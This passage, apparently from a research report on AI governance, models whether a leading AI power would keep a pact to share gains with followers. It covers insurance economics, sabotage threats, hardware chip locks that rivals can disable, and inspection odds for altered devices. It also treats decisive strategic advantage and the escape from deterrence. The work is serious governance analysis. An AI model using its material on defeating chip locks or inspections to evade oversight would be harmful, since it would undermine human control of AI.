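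An insurance pact fails for the same reason. In the all-or-nothing contest with a fresh draw each year, square-root preferences and a discount factor β of 0.95, a winner willingly keeps to an equal split if it has no other insurance. But if a winner that leaves can buy insurance elsewhere at a fair price, it can exchange this year's whole prize and an even chance of each later one for a steady 52.5 per cent of the prize every year, more than the 50 per cent it gets by staying. Leaving would also be better at any other discount factor below 1.

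The leader can buy that insurance only if someone will sell it. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff doubt that anyone except the cheated banks would turn away a defaulter that pays cash up front. Their argument is persuasive for a small country or an AI company with a modest lead, but less so for a state that has captured most of the world's income. If such a state lost its lead, only the rival that had overtaken it would be rich enough to compensate it, and that rival is also the party it had cheated.

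Bulow and Rogoff also assume that bankers keep every contract they sign. *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* drops that assumption and models lending with no outside enforcement. Lending survives in its model because the parties respond to a breach by "cheating any cheater". Similarly, if a leader broke its promise and then bought shares in its rivals' AI companies to protect itself against being overtaken, the rivals' governments might seize them.

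Low interest rates could also deter default, because savings would then be a poor substitute for credit. Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009), in *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt*, show that debt can be sustained without sanctions when rates are low enough. An AI boom in which everyone wanted to borrow for chips and factories would probably raise rates. Martins-da-Rocha, Phan and Vailakis (2017), in a preliminary paper, find that rates cannot be very low if leaving always costs a party at least some minimum fraction of its income. In their model, a defaulter can save but not borrow, and the most a party will repay is the present value of what default would cost it. The formula for *s* likewise sets the value of all the leader's payments equal to the value of its losses from leaving. Being able to save removes the insurance motive for staying, but a leader that left would still lose trade and face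 the penalty.

### What a bad reputation costs

A leader that broke a sharing pact might lose other governments' trust in matters unrelated to AI. Cole and Kehoe accept Bulow and Rogoff's claim that a reputation for repaying debt can't support lending by itself, but they dispute that lending therefore needs sanctions. Governments have many relationships at once, and a default in one may damage another. In their example, an oil company negotiating a drilling lease withdraws when the government defaults on its bank loans.

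Whether this supports any debt depends on how long the other relationship stays valuable. Cole and Kehoe find that if its benefits are large and last forever, it can support a lot of lending without sanctions. If the benefits eventually become small, lending falls to zero, just as it did without the extra relationship.

For the leader to pay 20 per cent instead of 4.75 per cent, other countries' trust would have to be worth about 16 per cent of its income every year. An alliance that protects a country from invasion might be worth that much. But a runaway leader would need allies, bases and treaties less as its lead grew, so the benefits of being trusted would fade. Its reputation would give it the strongest reason to share in the early years, when it would probably be sharing anyway.

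Cole and Kehoe mention research that finds little historical evidence of direct sanctions on defaulting countries, except in the 19th century, when creditors' governments sometimes sent troops. If most countries have repaid without facing sanctions, reputation must have been part of the reason. But those countries were usually weaker than their creditors, whereas an AI leader would be stronger than its followers.

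### Threats of sabotage

Followers could threaten to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories. Most writing on such threats is about slowing a rival down rather than making it share its gains. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in 2025. In this scenario, states hold back from a bid for dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage it.

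Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examine a similar scenario. It requires little cooperation, and the threat of sabotage alone might slow AI development. Their main worry is whether it would last, since rivals must be able to see and damage each other's projects. Both are probably possible while training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security at each project would also have to stay within a narrow range, strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival state's saboteurs. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

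Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a timing problem that matters more for a sharing pact. They consider a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, and assume that it would let its owner defeat any rival, even a nuclear-armed one. A rival that saw this coming might risk a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would not escalate. But it would have to attack before the system was finished because, they point out, a decisive advantage means that rivals can no longer deter the owner.

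A sharing pact pays out after the race, when sabotage may no longer work. The threat of sabotage is then useful only against a leader whose lead is economic. Followers would have a strong motive to act against such a leader. If they produced a tenth of world output and the leader the rest, a 20 per cent share would be worth 36 years of their own income. But the leader would know that followers could lose everything by attacking a nuclear power, and would take the threat less seriously.

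The threat could still be useful before the race ends. Each rival could agree to leave the other's project alone in return for assets posted in advance. Barnett and Scher list benefit sharing as one idea worth studying for moving from mutual threats to an agreement.

### Assets posted in advance

An asset that a rival posts as a bond must keep some value for its owner while the pact lasts, through either its income or its eventual return, because an asset given away for good cannot be taken away later. *Mutual Savings and Ex-Ante Payments* (2005) finds something similar in a model of informal insurance groups: up-front payments make much larger groups stable when combined with joint savings but do little on their own.

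In the formula, a bond is a penalty that the followers already hold. It solves much of the credibility problem, since keeping an asset is easier than mounting an attack. But it is hard to make a bond large enough. Few governments own assets worth three years of their country's income, and even a bond of that size would soon be small relative to a runaway leader's income.

Suppose each rival posts a bond worth 3.05 years of its income, enough to support a 20 per cent share when φ is 0.95. The leader's income then grows while the bond's value stays the same. This table shows the share the bond can support after that growth.

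| Leader's income, compared with when it posted the bond | Bond, in years of income | Share it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.05 | 20% |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 12% |
| 10 times | 0.3 | 6% |
| 100 times | 0.03 | 4.9% |

Without a bond, the leader would pay 4.75 per cent. A bond that earns interest stays effective somewhat longer, but a runaway leader by definition grows faster than ordinary investments. A fixed bond therefore protects followers well against a small lead but hardly at all against a runaway one, which is the outcome they most want to insure against.

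A stake in the leader's own success doesn't have this weakness. Let *e* be the part of the leader's income that comes from assets the followers could take over if it broke the pact, such as data centres on their territory. Leaving then costs the leader *e* in every later year as well as its lost trade, and the limit becomes

$$s\le\beta(1-\varphi+e)$$

Pledged assets that provide 16 per cent of the leader's income support a share of 20 per cent. This holds even if the leader becomes a thousand times richer, as long as those assets still provide 16 per cent of its income.

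A pledged asset can work as a penalty even if the followers cannot use it. A data centre abroad may be worthless to its host once the leader withdraws its models, but seizing it still deprives the leader of the income. An asset with little value to the followers is also safer to pledge, because they have little reason to seize it from a leader that has kept its word.

### Shares in each other's success

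Rival blocs could also buy shares in each other's AI companies. If each owned a fifth of the other's, whichever fell behind would receive a fifth of the winner's profits as dividends, with no separate payment needed after the race. But the winner's government could nationalise the foreign-owned shares. The loser could retaliate by seizing the winner's shares in its own companies, but shares in the losing companies would be worth little.

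Suppose each bloc owns a fraction *e* of the other's income, the follower's income is *r* times the leader's, and breaking the pact ends both holdings. The leader respects the arrangement if

$$e\le\beta(1-\varphi)+\beta er,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad e\le\frac{\beta(1-\varphi)}{1-\beta r}$$

With φ and β both at 0.95, the largest holding that survives is as follows.

| Leader's part of the two blocs' income | Largest cross-holding the leader respects |
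|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 90% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 4.8% |

Two blocs with equal incomes could safely swap claims on almost all of their income, since a bloc that seized the other's property would lose as much as it gained. But once one bloc has 90 per cent of the income, these cross-holdings add only about half a percentage point to what it would pay anyway to keep its trade.

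Cross-holdings might still help indirectly. A bloc that owned part of its rival's companies would have less to gain from racing them. A large holding might also create a lobby against seizure inside the leading country, if investors there feared that a government willing to seize foreigners' shares would seize theirs next. The formula includes neither effect.

### Savings that cut both ways

Rivals could build up a joint fund, which a defaulter forfeits, instead of posting separate bonds. *Efficient Risk Sharing with Limited Commitment and Storage* (Ábrahám and Laczó, 2014) adds such a fund to Kocherlakota's model. With a larger fund, each party loses more by leaving, so the parties can share more risk. If the fund's return matches the parties' discount rate, full insurance eventually becomes self-enforcing.

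The all-or-nothing contest gives an idea of the size. With square-root preferences and a discount factor of 0.5 from one draw to the next, the most a winner would pay without a fund was 36 per cent. Now suppose the parties jointly own a fund *K*, measured against one period's total. At a return that matches their patience, the fund doubles each period, so they can split interest of *K* equally and leave the original sum untouched. An equal split survives if

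$$\frac{\sqrt{0.5+K/2}}{1-0.5}\;\ge\;1.5$$

which requires a fund of only an eighth of one period's total. A discount factor of 0.5 corresponds to a draw every 13 or 14 years if the yearly factor is 0.95, so "one period's total" could be a large sum.

That calculation assumes that no party can save alone. If a winner that left could save and buy fair insurance elsewhere, as in Bulow and Rogoff's argument, it could secure a steady 75 per cent of one period's total, and the joint fund would have to be four times as large to keep the winner in the pact. So although saving together strengthens a pact, the ability to save alone weakens it.

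*Mutual Insurance, Individual Savings, and Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2000) finds that better ways of storing wealth can leave households either better or worse off. In its model, the parties use up-front payments only in the first period, and differences in their savings serve that purpose afterwards. In every example Ábrahám and Laczó calculated, introducing a way to save made people worse off overall after counting the years of sacrifice needed to build the fund, even where the long-run gains were large. Where people could already save privately, though, adding a joint fund always helped.

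Compulsory outside insurance can have similarly mixed effects. Attanasio and Ríos-Rull's *Consumption smoothing in island economies* shows that public insurance against shocks that hit a whole community can improve or damage its members' private arrangements, and that Mexico's PROGRESA programme crowded out some private transfers. An international fund that compensated every country for the disruption AI caused, whether or not it had honoured a sharing pact, would also risk weakening private arrangements, because it would cushion a leader that walked away.

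A joint fund also needs a guard. Ábrahám and Laczó suggest watchmen for a village's grain store, divorce law for a couple's savings and international organisations for countries, and they mention the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, as an example of joint savings. These work because the guard is stronger than any one member, or can call on someone who is. The fund would have to own shares in the leading AI developers to keep pace with a runaway leader, and the most valuable of those developers would end up inside the leader's borders. A custodian abroad could hold the share certificates but could not make the companies pay.

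### Chips that rivals can switch off

The leader might be unable to seize an asset that stops working when someone tampers with it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips that carry a second, secure processor inside a protective casing. The secure processor checks what the chip is doing, can block forbidden work, and disables the chip if anyone breaks in. The chips could also need an operating licence that rivals renew, which would let each bloc shut down much of the others' computing power.

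Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use this power often. They see it as leverage that lagging states could use to make the leaders slow down or share technology, and they call it a less explosive variant of mutual sabotage. For a sharing pact, it has a clear advantage over an attack, because the followers can carry out the threat remotely, without destroying anything, and reverse it when payments resume.

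Suppose the locked chips produce half of the leader's income, and after a breach the leader needs several years to replace them with its own. Leaving also permanently reduces its income by 5 per cent.

| Years the chips stay off | Penalty | Largest share the leader would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 years | 7% |
| 3 | 1.4 years | 12% |
| 5 | 2.1 years | 15% |
| 8 | 3.2 years | 21% |

Sytsma cites estimates that building a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years, which would put the share between about 10 and 18 per cent. That is two to four times what trade alone supports. Because the penalty is a fraction of the leader's current income, it grows as the leader does.

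The lock loses force as the leader builds unlocked chips. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave such an agreement, though the others would have time to react. They suggest keeping the supply chain spread out so that no bloc can make advanced chips alone. A pact could also treat building an unmonitored chip factory as a breach in itself, which would let the followers act while the lock still covered most of the leader's computers. The followers would need to be willing to switch off those computers early, even while the leader was still paying, since Sytsma found that followers' leverage shrinks as a lead widens.

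Both sides also have to trust the lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the casing for the other's chips, or that each device could carry two secure processors, one from each bloc, and shut down if they disagreed. Inspectors could take apart a random sample. If someone had altered a thousand devices and inspectors tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one altered device. Aarne and Petrie describe the more ambitious parts as speculative, especially for military systems, where nobody yet knows how to stop an army from swapping locked chips for unlocked ones during a war.

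A switch that can punish a defaulter can also be used for extortion. Followers who could turn off half the leader's income might demand far more than the agreed share, and a leader that expected this would refuse to install the switch. Aarne and Petrie instead propose building rules into the chips that can be changed only if all members, or a large majority, sign the change, so that no single state could tighten or abandon the terms. However, chips can't easily check whether a payment has arrived, so someone would have to certify it. The same difficulty affects their proposal that chips run a new model only after its developer has shared it with the other members, which they think would need a trusted third party to hold the model in the meantime.

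## Does the pact hold among more than two parties?

In most of the calculations so far, a party that breaks the pact ends up alone. With three or more parties, several can leave together and keep insuring one another, so each loses less by leaving. Several leaders could drop the followers this way. The followers can punish a leader only if they act together.

### When lucky parties leave together

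Suppose three parties each have an even chance every year of earning 1 or nothing, independently of one another, and agree to split the total equally. Each has square-root utility and a discount factor of 0.78.

- If only one party is lucky, it keeps a third of its income, which lowers its score this year by 0.42. Staying in the pact is worth 0.148 a year more than going it alone, or 0.52 over all later years, so it stays.
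- If two are lucky, each gives up a third of its income and loses 0.18 this year. If they leave together they can still insure each other, and the third party adds only 0.044 a year to that. Over all later years this is worth 0.16, so they leave.

Neither of the two would have left alone. *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) adds the possibility of members leaving together to the theory of insurance without courts. In its model, a group is stable only if no smaller group of its lucky members would do better by leaving. The smaller group counts as a threat only if it is stable itself, since nobody would leave to join a group about to fall apart.

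The next table applies their rule to larger groups that split everything equally, with the same incomes and preferences as in the example. These figures, and the later ones about AI rivals, are this report's own illustrations.

| Number of parties | Patience needed if members can only leave alone | Patience needed if lucky members can leave together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.739 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 0.741 | 0.806 |
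| 4 | 0.747 | 0.862 |
| 5 | 0.754 | 0.902 |
| 10 | 0.776 | 0.974 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, any number of parties could share equally if members could only leave individually. If members can leave together, at most seven parties can share equally.

Genicot and Ray prove that there is always a limit to how large a stable group can be, even if members share less than equally and base payments on past luck, because each new member adds less insurance than the one before. Suppose groups of every size could last. A group of a hundred would already give its members nearly all the insurance that a larger group could. In a group of ten thousand, any hundred lucky members could therefore leave and insure each other almost as well, so they would pay almost nothing to stay. A group that large nearly always has a hundred lucky members, so the unlucky would hardly ever get help, and everyone would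 do better in a group of a hundred.

Genicot and Ray also calculate an example with ten people, who each earn 3 in a good year and 2 in a bad one. Good years come 40 per cent of the time, and the discount factor is 0.83. For each group, the table shows how much of the benefit of full insurance among all ten people it could provide.

| Group size | If members can only leave alone | If lucky members can leave together |
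|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 61% | Group breaks up |
| 10 | 85% | Group breaks up |

Genicot and Ray expect the ten people to form three groups of three and leave one person out. On average, each person then gets 34 per cent of the benefit instead of 85 per cent. The groups of three also share less than they otherwise would, because two lucky members could break away from the third.

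More risk can make this worse. In another example, Genicot and Ray raise the gap between good and bad incomes for a community of three. At first all three can insure each other, but a pair can't. With a larger gap, pairs become strong enough to break up the community, and with a larger gap still, all three can stay together again. Fitzsimons, Malde and Vera-Hernández (2017) point out in *Group Size and the Efficiency of Informal Risk Sharing* that once subgroups can leave, theory no longer predicts whether larger groups insure better.

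A group can sometimes stop its lucky members from leaving together by having them pay different amounts. In one of Genicot and Ray's examples, two lucky members draw lots to decide who pays 0.33 and who pays 0.13. The one who pays less is content to stay, and the other won't leave by itself. Followers who faced two AI leaders could excuse one of them from most of its payment so that it wouldn't leave with the other.

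### How large groups are in practice

Two parties can replace the threat to end all insurance with a punishment that the injured party would want to carry out. Bold explains in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* that this is harder with many parties, because any small group of them would gain by insuring each other again.

Bold works out the best pact that no subgroup would leave. Under the two-party rule, a party about to leave gets a share that depends only on its present luck. In a larger group, the members who might leave could divide their new group's benefits in many ways, and the pact has to match only one of those divisions. The best one to match is the one closest to the existing terms, so members who did well in the past still get more.

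Bold and Broer (2015), in *Risk-Sharing in Village Economies Revisited*, tested the idea on the three Indian villages that Ligon and colleagues had studied. Their test compares how households' consumption responds to gains and to losses of income. If households can only leave alone, a village of 30 or more should show a large difference:

- A household is tempted to leave only when its income rises, so the others have to let it consume much more.
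- When its income falls, it has no reason to leave, and many neighbours share the loss, so its consumption hardly changes.

In a group of two, by contrast, when one household's share of the total rises, the other's falls by the same amount, so small groups should show little difference between gains and losses.

Bold and Broer measured how much consumption growth varied among village households whose incomes had risen, and divided it by the same figure for households whose incomes had fallen or stayed the same. They found no clear difference between the two groups. They then fitted both models to the amount of insurance in each village and compared the results.

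| Village | Data | Model where households leave alone | Model where groups can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurepalle | 0.75 | 35 | 1.02 |
| Kanzara | 0.64 | 39 | 0.99 |
| Shirapur | 0.60 | 37 | 1.04 |

When Bold and Broer also required the first model to match the lack of a difference, it could do so only by predicting almost perfect insurance, which the villages didn't have. The model with group departures matched both features with insurance groups of four households, while the samples from the three villages had between 31 and 37 households. The published version, *Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited* (Bold and Broer, 2021), also finds that the largest groups the model allows are much smaller than a typical village.

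The evidence for groups of exactly four is weaker than the evidence for small groups. The model requires household risk aversion between 4 and 7, on a scale where logarithmic preferences score 1, but Ligon and colleagues had estimated about 1.5 for the same villages. With logarithmic preferences, the groups shrink to two and provide too little insurance. Bold and Broer also had to simplify the calculation by treating everyone else in a household's group as a single party. They inferred the groups from consumption patterns and did not observe who helped whom.

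Outside insurance can shrink the groups further. VoxEU's summary of this research describes a simulated tax in Kanzara that moves income from the lucky to the unlucky. Raising the tax from zero to 10 per cent cuts the predicted group from four households to three and leaves the villagers less well insured. Raising it again, to 30 per cent, doesn't change the group's size and crowds out hardly any private insurance.

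### A bloc that drops the rest

A pact among many AI rivals might therefore break up even if every member would keep a two-party pact. Two or three leading countries could keep insuring each other against slipping back and stop paying everyone else. Armstrong (2026), in *An ergodic theorem for multi-period mutual insurance*, proves an extreme version of this for a very large population and a fixed end date, where people in the same position can break their contracts together. Short-term insurance among people in the same position then does as well as any other contract, including long-term contracts and contracts between people in different positions. The result applies loosely at best to AI powers, which are few and whose rivalry has no fixed end, but it suggests that insurance is easiest to arrange among rivals who are still level and renew it often.

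A bloc might also want to leave the others behind permanently. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the world economy. If larger economies grow faster, 51 of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that no group ever outgrew the rest.

Genicot and Ray's rule that only a stable group is a credible threat shows where the splitting would stop. Suppose any majority can outgrow the minority, everyone wants the largest possible share of world output, and nobody will join a majority that would itself split.

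1. Two people stay together, because neither is a majority.
2. Three people don't, because two of them can drop the third and nothing then threatens the pair.
3. Four people stay together. Three of them could drop the fourth, but the three would then split in turn, so nobody joins them.
4. Five, six or seven people don't stay together, because four of them are a majority and can hold together afterwards.

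The pattern continues, and the stable groups have 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 members. In a group of 100, 64 members would drop the other 36 and then stop, because they would fear another split.

That fear is easily outweighed, though. Suppose 33 of the 64 consider dropping the other 31, expecting that 32 of them will then drop the last one. Each of the 33 has a one-in-33 chance of losing everything and otherwise doubles its share of world output from a 64th to a 32nd. With square-root preferences, its average score rises from 0.125 to 0.171, so it takes the risk. It would refuse only if it were much more averse to being dropped.

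Forethought gives four reasons why fear of the precedent might not stop a bloc from leaving the rest behind.

- **Risk-taking.** The members might accept the danger, as people do when they stage a coup knowing that others could later do the same to them.
- **Ideology.** A shared belief, such as support for democracy, might unite the bloc, and its members might not expect part of it to find a similar reason to exclude the others.
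- **Commitment.** The members might use AI to bind themselves never to split.
- **Government power.** The bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop one half of its economy from breaking away from the other.

Forethought finds the arguments from ideology and government power the most convincing. Both make a pact between the United States and China harder to sustain, because each is a single country with its own government, and the most likely blocs would form along ideological lines around one or the other. Ideology could also protect some followers. Forethought thinks many Americans would dislike shutting out other democracies, especially if it made America poorer too. The commitment argument helps followers because a bloc that could bind itself never to split could presumably also bind itself to keep paying them. They should ask for that promise before the bloc gets ahead.

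### Followers who have to act together

A runaway leader would pay the followers mainly to keep their trade, so the followers have to be willing to stop trading with it as a group. But each of them would rather keep trading while the others stop.

Suppose ten equal followers threaten an embargo that would cost the leader 5 per cent of its income. With a discount factor of 0.95, the leader would pay them up to 4.75 per cent, or 0.475 per cent each. If everyone knows that one follower would keep trading, the embargo would cost the leader only 4.5 per cent, and the most it would pay falls to 4.28 per cent. Together, the ten followers lose 0.475 per cent of the leader's income. But if they still share the payments equally, the follower that would keep trading bears only a tenth of that loss, and it would keep all its gains from trade during an embargo. A single follower could weaken the threat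 much more if it could replace what the others used to sell.

The followers could reduce this problem by paying only those who joined the embargo. The follower that did not join would then lose its whole 0.475 per cent. The leader might still buy it off, especially if it supplied something important.

Suppose there are five followers, and their trade again adds 5 per cent to the leader's income. One, which makes chip equipment, accounts for 4 of those 5 points, and the other four account for a quarter of a point each. The leader pays 4.75 per cent, which the followers split equally, so each gets 0.95 per cent. The leader could offer the equipment maker 2 per cent to stay and drop the others. It would then pay 2 per cent and lose the 1 per cent gained from trade with the other four, instead of paying 4.75 per cent, and the equipment maker would get more than twice as much. To prevent this,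 the pact must give the other four no more than 0.95 per cent in total. A pact meant to help the countries furthest behind would therefore mostly pay those the leader needs most.

Followers may also desert each other out of fear. Genicot and Ray consider four people, two lucky and two unlucky, where the lucky pair would like to leave with one of the others. Both unlucky people would rather stay, since they are about to receive help and would be better insured in the group of four. But if each believes that the other will go if she doesn't, she may agree to leave to avoid being left behind. An AI leader could exploit this by negotiating with each follower separately and in secret.

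The leader could also offer terms that each follower would find hard to refuse. Forethought suggests that if the United States produced more than half of world output, it could use the prospect of a sudden end to trade to negotiate a deal. The deal would spare everyone the loss of trade but still let the United States outgrow the rest. A follower that expected the others to sign would gain little by holding out.

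Followers with more than one AI supplier could bargain for better terms and might need a pact less. Forethought notes that if the American government banned AI sales abroad, American companies could lose business to Chinese ones. If one supplier pulled far ahead, followers would lose the choice between suppliers.

Followers that together produced more than half of world output could outgrow the leader, but only if they stayed united. A leader with 40 per cent of world output would need partners with just over 10 per cent to form a majority, and it could offer them a larger share of the gains than they would get from the other followers.

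## What do existing AI models and promises show?

The earlier calculations drew on cases involving villages, debtor countries and oil fields. A few researchers have modelled promises between AI developers, and some companies and governments have made actual promises. Almost all of these models and promises concern the race itself, when the leader still has reason to fear its rivals.

### A pledge before anyone has won

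In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed spreading the benefits of AI through the Windfall Clause, a pledge by AI firms to give away part of any extreme profits. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack ask whether the clause would also make the AI race safer and whether firms would want to sign it.

The starting point is a race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each firm has a capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety reduces its speed by one unit. The fastest firm wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much firms mind losing. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as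 a disaster.

Suppose the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level Δ below the leader's. The leader can therefore afford only the level of safety, *S*, at which the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking:

$$S-\Delta=(1-e)S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad S=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* at 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

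With the clause, the winner gives a fraction τ of the prize to good causes. Firms value that money less than their own profits, by a fraction *d*. Losers then miss out on less, and *e* shrinks to

$$e\cdot\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}$$

This table continues the example with *d* at 0.2.

| Share pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 5% | 42% | 0.41 |
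| 20% | 48% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 |
| 65% | 100% | 0.87 |

Pledging about two thirds of the prize more than doubles the leader's expected payoff, because the leader no longer has to cut corners to stay ahead. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from signing in a wide range of cases, especially dangerous ones. In their main example, two firms that don't yet know who is ahead would both pledge the whole prize if *d* is below about 0.4. With five firms, the limit in their formula rises to 0.67, because more competitors make the race more dangerous.

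They then test whether firms would withdraw after learning each other's capabilities, and find that firms usually wouldn't. A leader might want a weaker clause, but it would rather keep the original than have none.

However, this test comes while a disaster is still possible. Once the leader has won safely, its payoff is 0.87 if it pays and 1 if it refuses, and refusing no longer puts anyone at risk. Bova and colleagues assume that it pays. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its pledge, but argue that firms have so much to gain from the clause that they will look for ways to make it credible.

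The table also shows that a permanent leader with a go-alone fraction of 0.95 would pay just under 5 per cent of its income to keep its trade. If rivals expected the winner to pay only that much, whatever the clause promised, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 42 per cent instead of 100.

Unlike a sharing pact, the clause gives the money to good causes, so it insures a losing firm only to the extent that the firm cares about those causes. In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single firm can block it.

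### Knowledge in return for restraint

A leader might keep a promise more reliably if breaking it would restart the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, studies a pact in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops its own research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they don't build weapons.

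Each period in their model has four steps.

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both states.
3. A discovery that moves the frontier forward may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race.
4. If the race continues, the leader may share some of what it knows.

Under the pact, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between the states stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both return to racing permanently.

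Whether this works depends on the size of the gap. In one of their examples, research produces a discovery 40 per cent of the time, and one frontier discovery in ten is transformative. The middle column below is this report's own calculation from those figures.

| Discoveries the laggard is behind | Its chance of winning a race | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | The laggard prefers to race |
| 2 | 24% | The pact holds |
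| 3 | 17% | The leader stops sharing |
| 4 | 12% | The leader stops sharing |

In this example, a discovery is worth 0.9 a period to a state that has it alone and 0.45 to each state if both have it, so the leader permanently loses 0.45 a period for every discovery it shares. The leader would get 5 a period less from losing the race than from winning it, so sharing is worthwhile only if the laggard has a good chance of winning. When Stafford and Trager make losing less harmful, so that this difference falls to 2, the leader won't share, however large or small its lead is.

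A distant laggard can still get a share of the gains if its research is dangerous. When accidents are harmful enough and ordinary discoveries aren't too valuable, the leader keeps sharing however far ahead it is, to prevent the laggard's accidents. This is one of the few reasons in any of these models for a runaway leader to keep sharing with a rival that can't catch up. It only applies if the laggard would otherwise continue its research and its accidents would hurt the leader.

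Stafford and Trager also compare sharing knowledge with paying cash. Cash doesn't help the laggard keep up, so the gap grows until the laggard would give up racing even without payment, and the leader could stop paying. Expecting this, the laggard would start racing again before then, so the deal can unravel back to the start. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. Shared knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. In other cases, cash sustains the deal and shared knowledge doesn't.

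This suggests that followers in a sharing pact should ask for payments that preserve their bargaining power. Money spent on their own chips and laboratories might also do that, but the leader would have to accept a rival permanently close behind.

The states can also reach a pact in some cases without perfect inspections. This holds both in a version of the model where the leader can't see whether the laggard is researching in secret and in one where the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. In the second version, the leader hands over a discovery on a fixed schedule, so the laggard only has to check that it arrives.

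The closest historical parallel is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear powers promised civilian technology, but not the weapons themselves, to countries that agreed not to acquire them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, although American security guarantees also helped limit the spread. Stafford and Trager note that some studies link receiving civilian nuclear help to a greater chance of seeking weapons.

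The AI pact has the same gap, because no state makes another move after one reaches transformative AI, and the leader does not share that last discovery. In the example, the pact would last 25 periods on average, after which the winner gets all the benefits of transformative AI and the loser suffers a loss in every period. Under the pact, the leader shares the smaller gains along the way, and in return the laggard gives up its chance at the largest one.

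### A pause that can run out of time

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants the United States and China to slow down AI development together. It published a detailed scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 and calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, lists distributing AI's benefits among the reasons for taking more time.

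Gan (2026), who also wrote the model of three racing laboratories, asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* how long two governments would keep to a pause like this without enforcement. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its progress by copying and has less to copy as the gap closes.

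In the main example, both governments value the possible outcomes in the same way:

- 3.2 for advancing secretly while the other side waits
- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances

Each government would like to cheat, so the pause needs inspections. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other side restarts and both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught, *q*, satisfies

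$$2.5\ge 3.2(1-q)+1.0\,q\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q\ge 0.32$$

Inspections also cost money, and neither government will spend more on them than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At the costs Gan assumes, this pays for enough inspection to uncover a secret programme after 18 months on average. To have a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time, inspectors need 6.89 months before the cheating government overtakes the other.

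The time a secret programme would need to close a given gap shrinks during the pause, even if both sides comply. They stop research but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a programme that starts later has more chips to use.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
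| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the pause stops being worthwhile between months 18 and 24. Gan puts the exact point at month 18.9.

If inspections cost half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. The game can't describe what happens after that, because a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart at month 36, so the date doesn't mark a breakdown. If inspections cost twice as much, the pause never begins. A two-month delay in responding to a cheat shortens cooperation from the original 18.9 months to 10.9. Agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research, and checking it, would extend cooperation from 18.9 months to 25.5.

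Cooperation would end much sooner if the two sides expected unequal shares of control over the outcome of a race. The main example assumes equal shares. If the leader expected 60 per cent, the follower would gain less from pausing, and cooperation would last only until month 2.9.

A promise to share could restore much of that time. In Gan's example, control is worth four times as much as survival alone, and the pause leaves each side with the same share of control it would have after a race. The last two rows are this report's own extension of Gan's calculation, in which the leader promises the follower a larger share if both keep to the pause.

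| Follower's part of control after the pause | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| 40%, the same as after a race | Month 2.9 |
| 45% | About month 13 |
| 50% | About month 17 |

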